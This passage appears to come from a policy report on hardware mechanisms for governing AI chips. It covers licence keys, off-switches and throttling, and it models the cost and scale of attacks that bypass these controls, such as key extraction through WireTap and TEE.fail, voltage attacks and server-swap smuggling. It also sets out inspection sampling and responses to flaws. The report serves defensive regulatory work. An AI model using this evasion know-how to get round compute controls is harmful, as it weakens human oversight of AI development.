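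The off-switch design makes the damage from a key theft permanent, because the authority can't replace public keys that are wired into the chip. Giving each batch its own key would also mean changing the pattern the factory prints on the chip. A designer could include a few spare public keys, along with antifuses that permanently retire a compromised one. The owner must not be able to block the retirement, so even retiring a key is easiest before the chip leaves the factory.

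#### Narrow powers

A licence should state how much use it allows and nothing else. If the chip has no command for switching off early or sending out data, someone who takes over the licensing system can't issue such a command. FlexHEG needs more care because the guarantee processor handles all the chip's data. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit that destroys the chip separate from that processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also discuss a category of work that the approvers could never forbid later, which might reassure a hospital or a university.

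A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates this on an A100 by restricting its L2 cache, a store of data that all the chip's cores share. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% when a language model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower mainly reduced performance during writing. The extra circuitry needed was negligible.

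Slowing the chip does less harm if somebody triggers the control by mistake, but it is too weak for an export rule. After an 80% cut, 10,000 smuggled chips would still do the work of 2,000, compared with 100 under the 1% limit in RAND's proposal. The difference between reading and writing is also similar to the case of the CMP 170HX, where a user recovered much of the lost speed by rewriting software to avoid the restricted operation. Ma and Forzani assume that attackers can't alter the chip, and they tested models in use rather than in training.

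#### Local expiry

If a chip enforces its own licence's expiry date, nobody needs the power to send it a shutdown command. The owner also knows the date in advance and has time to complain, find another supplier or go to court. A cyberattack on the licensing service wouldn't stop chips that still had valid licences.

The length of the licence determines how much protection this gives. Petrie suggests at least several days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. A 30-day licence gives an honest owner more time to deal with a failure, but it also gives a smuggler up to 30 days before it expires. A regulator could issue longer licences to owners who admit inspectors, since the inspectors can also check what those owners are doing.

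#### What the remedies leave unsolved

Under a treaty, rival states can hold keys jointly, which gives each some assurance that the others can't act alone. An export rule doesn't allow this. If the United States gave China a key with real power over licensing, China could help to license smuggled chips. Without such a key, Chinese buyers would need a foreign government's permission to use their own hardware. No arrangement of required signatures removes this conflict, because the rule exists to let the United States refuse licences. Ansari regards the objection to remote disabling as mainly political, and notes that nobody has designed a detailed system for sharing the authority.

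Rohlf warns that the rule gives no protection if buyers can choose comparable chips that aren't subject to it. Requiring only American companies to include an off-switch could therefore help their competitors. A foreign buyer can use an open design to check that the chip contains no hidden control, but not that the key holders will behave well in a crisis.

### An order of work

#### On chips already sold

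Regulators can register chips, seal servers and inspect them at short notice without changing the chips. They can also require owners to install current firmware and raise the minimum firmware version recorded in the chips' fuses. CNAS recommends country-level location checks, which it says governments could introduce immediately. Newsroom America describes one such check, in which the GPU has to respond to a signal, as the toughest option in the Chip Security Act.

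During this stage, governments should settle who will hold the licensing keys. Choosing the holders, writing the rules for refusing a licence and rehearsing the response to a lost key need no new hardware, and every later design depends on them. Petrie (2024) suggests that firmware and later hardware could use identical licences. The off-switches could not, because each block has to receive its own licence, but the same authority could still approve those licences.

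#### In the next firmware

The next step is to add the licence check, which keeps the regulator's key in the firmware and tracks used licences either in fuses or through fresh requests at each start. The same release should add the minimum version, licence number and usage count to the GPU's signed report. Petrie wants researchers with no ties to the chip maker to attack the firmware before release, since the maker has reasons to spend little on the work.

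Makers can ship new GPUs with this firmware and the matching minimum version. For GPUs already sold, governments could require the update for favourable treatment in future export applications, and makers could require it for warranty coverage. Neither requirement would persuade a smuggler who has no warranty and buys through shell companies, so the check would work best on chips sold after its release.

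Work on FlexHEG parts for existing servers can start at the same time. A new network card inside a sealed server would be a useful first version for states that want to verify each other's large training runs.

#### Only in new silicon

Some protections have to wait for a new chip:

- a permanent lock on writing to the fuses that hold secrets;
- a connection from the security processor that halts the chip without the GSP's help;
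- enough protected storage to keep an unused allowance when the power goes off;
- an open root of trust, off-switch blocks and antifuses for disabling the chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would still matter for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones in that work between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which is no longer possible with built-in hardware.

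Lead times are so long that the research has to begin before anyone knows which rule governments will want, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues. A good first purchase would be a small test chip with a few hundred off-switch blocks in several versions, some protected against voltage disturbance and some not. Outside teams could then measure how often an attack defeats one block, whether the same attack also defeats neighbouring blocks, and how much larger the protected blocks have to be.

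## Estimating evasion across many chips and responding to a break

A limit on large training runs can still work if an attacker bypasses the controls on a few chips. At peak speed, one H100 would need about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, while 10,000 would need about 12 days. The assessor therefore has to estimate how many chips an attacker could free from the controls before anyone responds, and at what cost. If a rule protects a secret, such as a model's weights, one compromised chip may be enough to leak it.

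### A simple cost model

An attacker's total cost is roughly:

total cost = fixed research cost + (cost per chip × number of chips)

The attacker pays once for the research needed to find a flaw and turn it into a reliable method. The cost per chip covers labour, equipment and any chips the attacker ruins. The figures below are invented to show how the model behaves.

| Illustrative attack | Research cost | Cost per chip | Total for 10 chips | Total for 10,000 chips |
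|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | $5 million | $1 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Quick physical attack | $1 million | $100 | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Invasive attack on each chip | $5 million | $50,000 | $5.5 million | $505 million |

A software-only attack costs almost the same for 10 chips as for 10,000. If someone publishes the tool, nobody else has to pay for the research, as happened for owners of Nvidia's graphics cards. A physical attack can still be the cheapest of the three if the research is easy and each chip takes little time.

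Failed attempts can account for most of the cost of an invasive attack. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000, half of them fail, and each failure destroys a $30,000 chip. On average, freeing one chip then takes two attempts and destroys one other chip, which gives the $50,000 in the table.

Whether an attack "scales" also depends on the attacker's motive. A smuggler will stop when freeing a chip costs more than the working chip is worth, so $50,000 per chip would probably be too much. A group that wants the computing power at any price is limited only by its budget, and with $1 billion it could free 10,000 chips at almost $100,000 each.

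### Whether physical attacks scale

Ansari claims that physical attacks by states do not scale. This is reasonable for invasive attacks, in which a specialised laboratory opens each chip and works on its circuits. Ansari describes the cheaper physical attacks open to non-state groups as "selective rather than industrial", but recent evidence makes that description harder to defend.

At eight GPUs per server, 10,000 GPUs would fill 1,250 servers. SecurityWeek reported that extracting a key with the WireTap attack takes up to 45 minutes. At that rate, one person would need about 940 hours, or 23 working weeks, to extract a key from every server. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $94,000, or less than $10 per GPU. At the 15 minutes reported for TEE.fail, the work would take about eight working weeks.

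This is an illustration rather than a forecast. The reported times come from researchers who had already prepared their equipment and method. An attacker would also have to shut down each server, take it out of its rack, open it, put it back and deal with failures. Different server models may need different preparation. Chuang and colleagues had to work out how Intel's processors spread data across at least eight memory modules, because their equipment could observe only one channel. Even if these problems made the job ten times as long, a team of ten could finish it in 23 weeks.

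The attack could also be much quicker than in the illustration. One stolen Intel key can sign false reports for software running on any processor, so the owner may need to attack only one server, which takes 45 minutes instead of 940 hours. If there is a register of processor identities, like the list of approved processors that Chuang and colleagues suggest, the owner has to extract a separate key for each declared server.

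The 940 hours apply only to rules that rely on the CPU's reports. For a licence check on the GPU itself, the closest evidence is still the 15-hour voltage attack on Nvidia's mining card.

The one published estimate of the cost of extracting keys in bulk is in *SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022), which estimated that compromising about 720,000 Intel machines with known methods would cost $36 million, or $50 a machine. Server processors in guarded buildings would probably cost more to attack, but the estimate is another reason not to assume that per-machine costs will stop a well-funded group.

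Assessors should accept Ansari's claim for circuit editing and probing, at least until somebody measures the cost, but not for attacks that need only brief access to the memory slots or power supply.

### What a sample of inspections can show

Inspections can limit how many chips a covert adversary dares to alter. If the owner has altered a share *x* of the chips, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is:

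1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*

If 1% of chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the share of chips they would identify as altered falls to 0.5%, and the probability of finding at least one becomes 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. Inspectors would have to examine about 600 chips to get back to 95%.

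| Share of chips altered | Inspectors recognise all | Inspectors recognise half | Inspectors recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |

The bottom row shows why this method suits rules about large numbers of chips. If an owner has altered 10 chips out of 10,000, a sample of 300 will probably miss all of them.

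Inspectors should choose each chip separately from the whole register, even though it is more convenient to open far fewer servers and examine every chip in them. An owner who alters chips probably alters whole servers at a time. If 1% of servers are affected, inspectors who open 38 servers and examine all eight GPUs in each will check 304 chips, but will have only a 32% chance of including an affected server.

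#### The effort required

Shavit (2023) estimated in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners sent the chips to a central site. At that rate, one inspector could check a sample of 300 in less than four months.

Shavit also calculated how many inspections a worldwide system would need. In that design, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, and inspectors check these records on a random sample of chips. With 10 million chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. This would take about 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The calculation allows for the chance that a chip saved no fingerprint during the run. An alteration that inspectors can't recognise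 would reduce detection in the same way.

All of this covers chips that the regulator knows about. Finding hidden sites is much harder. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one covert site within two years. For a training run of 10^25 operations split across sites of 16 chips, inspectors would need to make 24,112 visits a year if they detected every covert site they visited, and 48,224 if they detected only half. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. With 2,048 chips at each site, halving the detection rate raises the number from 329 to 1,525 a year. It more than quadruples because there are so few sites to find that inspectors must repeat visits.

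#### Whether inspectors would recognise an altered chip

Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide from a later inspection, particularly if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. This is plausible for circuit editing and probing but much less convincing for the cheaper attacks. An owner can remove a memory interposer before an inspector arrives, and software that copies a key may leave no mark, so the attacks that scale best are often the hardest for an inspector to detect.

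Repeating the inspection helps only if inspectors missed the alteration by chance. If they have an independent 50% chance of recognising each altered chip they inspect, four samples of 300 chips would together miss a 1% alteration rate only about 0.2% of the time. If their method can't reveal a particular attack, more visits won't find it. A regulator should measure the recognition rate by giving inspectors a mixture of altered and normal chips, without telling them which is which.

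Destructive tests may reveal changes that an ordinary inspection misses, but they destroy the chips they test. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on hidden changes made to chips during manufacture, calculates that inspectors would have to destroy 8% of a batch of 100,000 chips to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 50 altered chips. If a batch of 10,000 contained only one altered chip, they would have to destroy 99% of the batch to have the same chance of finding it. Destructive tests therefore suit a suspected factory backdoor, which would affect many chips, better than occasional tampering by an owner.

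Inspectors also have to know they are looking at real chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers set out non-working copies of servers, with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials, test whether the equipment works, and use serial numbers only as a first screen. A signed report from a powered-on chip gives stronger confirmation, unless the owner has already extracted the chip's key.

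They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This was designed to confirm a chip's location, but a laboratory could also check the chip for tampering. Data centres already have procedures for swapping chips, and in a study of 1,056 GPUs, about 0.45% needed replacement each year. Sampling 300 chips from a fleet of 10,000 would remove 3% of them, which is much more disruptive than ordinary repairs, so regulators might need to lend replacements.

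Inspectors should supplement random visits with other evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections, video surveillance of data centres and storage sites, and staff interviews. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, favours timed location checks, followed by physical inspections where results are suspicious. Targeted visits find more violations for the same effort, but the probabilities in the table hold only for random samples.

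### Responding to a known flaw

A regulator should agree on the response with chip makers and owners before anyone finds a flaw, because several of the steps below need contracts, staff or spare chips.

#### Confirm what the flaw allows

The regulator's laboratory should reproduce the attack on chips it has bought itself and determine which models and firmware versions are vulnerable. It should also find out whether the attack requires physical access, how long it takes per chip, and whether a key stolen from one machine works on others. These findings are inputs to the cost model.

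The most urgent question is whether a compromised chip still needs a licence to run. If the flaw only lets an owner falsify reports, the regulator can stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence. This won't work if the flaw lets the chip run without one.

#### Decide whether an update can fix it

| Location of the flaw | Can an update fix chips already sold? | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
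| Driver or replaceable firmware | Usually | Require the fix and block old versions |
| Read-only start-up code | Only if corrected code can take over before an attacker acts | Require new motherboard firmware, or exclude the model |
| A secret stored in fuses | No, once an attacker has copied it | Revoke that chip's identity, or exclude the model |
| Memory-encryption circuits | No | Accept reports only from servers in secure buildings |
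| Response to a disturbed power supply | Rarely | Rely on seals and inspections, or replace the chip |

*TEE Anchor* recommends checking who controls a machine as a defence against the memory-encryption flaw until makers change the hardware. That can take years, so the regulator should plan for these checks to be the normal arrangement for the affected processors.

A fixable flaw can become permanent when the maker stops supporting the product. Intel stops providing updates to most customers at the end of a processor's servicing period, though it may offer further support for a fee. An assessor should compare that date with how long the governance claim must hold. A five-year claim about a processor with three years of support left needs either a paid extension or a plan to replace the processor.

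#### Raise the minimum version

The regulator has to raise the minimum firmware version both in the list its own verifier uses and in the chips' fuses. As Shavit points out, an owner could keep old firmware until shortly before an inspection. The regulator should therefore demand a report soon after the deadline instead of waiting for the next visit.

The deadline depends on when owners can get the fix. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six serious flaws in Intel's SGX across six motherboard makers, and found that half of the product lines had an update within about 52 days of a flaw becoming public. Owners then had to install it. As with EntrySign, a regulator can't assume that chips are repaired on the day the chip maker releases a fix.

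Default settings can add a much longer delay. Intel supplies the reference data that verifiers use to decide whether a machine is up to date, and by default it supplies new requirements 12 months after a flaw is disclosed. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists TDX flaws that were disclosed on 10 February 2026 but whose fixes the default does not require until 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier using the default could still accept a machine without those fixes as up to date.

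The delay has a commercial purpose. Intel warns that enforcing a new minimum immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* explains that verifiers can request the newest requirements immediately, or those of a specific intermediate update. A regulator should request the newest requirements, then set its own shorter grace period.

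The same commercial pressure can lead a verifier to abandon the minimum. Van Schaik and colleagues found that PowerDVD, a program for playing protected Blu-ray discs, continued to trust unpatched computers because its makers could not expect every customer to update. The researchers extracted the discs' decryption keys. Data centres will ask regulators for similar exemptions, and a regulator should decide in advance who can grant one and for how long.

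#### Revoke keys

Revocation should block every identity whose key may have leaked, and the system has to remain usable when the list of revoked identities is long. In an older Intel scheme that concealed which processor had signed a report, each check took longer as the number of revoked machines grew. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that publishing 720,000 stolen keys would make one check take about an hour. An attacker could publish keys in this way to stop honest machines from proving their status. If every chip has a separate, visible identity, the verifier can look it up quickly even in a very long list.

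A secret that many chips share can be harder to replace than a single chip's identity. The Secret blockchain, for example, gave all its protected servers the same master secret, and its design made that secret difficult to change after researchers extracted it. A regulator should rehearse replacing any key that many chips share.

A regulator might also identify a chip by measuring its physical behaviour instead of relying on a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. The method would need much larger tests, including against owners who try to imitate another chip, before a regulator could use it to replace stolen keys.

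#### Shorten licences

If chips still obey their licences, licence length limits how much work an owner can do after a refusal. The table assumes 10,000 H100s, each with one full licence left and running at 10^15 operations a second.

| Licence length | Maximum remaining use | Maximum operations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70,000 chip-days | 6 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 300,000 chip-days | 2.6 × 10^25 |
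| 90 days | 900,000 chip-days | 7.8 × 10^25 |

After the refusal, the owner could still complete a training run above the EU's threshold with 30-day licences, but with 7-day licences only if the run had already started. Real training is slower than the peak rate, which gives the regulator some extra margin.

Shorter licences take effect only as the old ones expire. If a regulator normally issues 90-day licences and switches to 7-day ones when it learns of a flaw, some chips may still have nearly 90 days left. The regulator can switch before confirming the flaw, because the main burden on honest owners is more frequent renewals.

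This plan fails if the flaw lets the chip ignore its licence and the owner refuses updates. If the owner disconnects the chip, the new minimum version never reaches the fuses, and revocation has no effect because it applies only to reports, which the owner no longer sends. The loss then continues for the rest of the chip's useful life, perhaps several years, unless somebody finds and seizes the chip.

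A high update rate can therefore be misleading. If owners install a fix on 95% of chips, the remaining 5% may include most of the chips whose owners want to evade the rule. In a fleet of 10,000, that is 500 chips, and the regulator should locate each one.

#### Inspect and replace

Inspectors should begin with chips that have stopped reporting, missed the update deadline or shown signs of a copied key. They should also keep examining a random sample, since a careful owner will try to make altered chips look normal.

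Chips with a flaw that no update can fix have to be confined to secure, inspected buildings or replaced. Replacement works only if the owner gives up the old chip, since otherwise they could still use it without a licence. The regulator should collect or destroy each old chip before licensing its replacement, and the maker's sales contract should state who pays.

### What to put in writing

An assessor should record three estimates that others can challenge: the cost per chip, the time to repair and the amount of evasion the regulator accepts. These example entries are for a fleet of 10,000 GPUs under a rule requiring 30-day licences.

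| Entry | What the assessor might write |
|---|---|
| Assumed cost per chip | No known software bypass of the current firmware. Physical bypass assumed to cost at least $5,000 a chip, but nobody has tested this. |
| Time to repair | 60 days to release a fix, 30 days to install it and up to 30 days for remaining licences to expire, making 120 days. |
| Residual evasion accepted | Up to 200 physically altered chips, based on a clean sample of 300 and inspectors who recognise half of altered chips. |

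The figure of 200 comes from the inspection formula. If inspectors find nothing in a random sample of 300, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of chips have an alteration they would recognise. If they would recognise only half of alterations, the limit is 2%, or 200 chips. At peak speed, 200 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10^25 operations. A regulator concerned with large training runs might therefore accept that risk, but one protecting model weights should not.

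The estimate of 200 does not cover a software bypass, which could remove the restrictions from every chip that runs the flawed version and whose owner refuses the update. The assessor should give the number of chips exposed to a bypass separately, even if it is all 10,000. Each estimate also needs a date, the evidence behind it and an event that would require a new one, such as the publication of attack code or a successful test on the same chip model.
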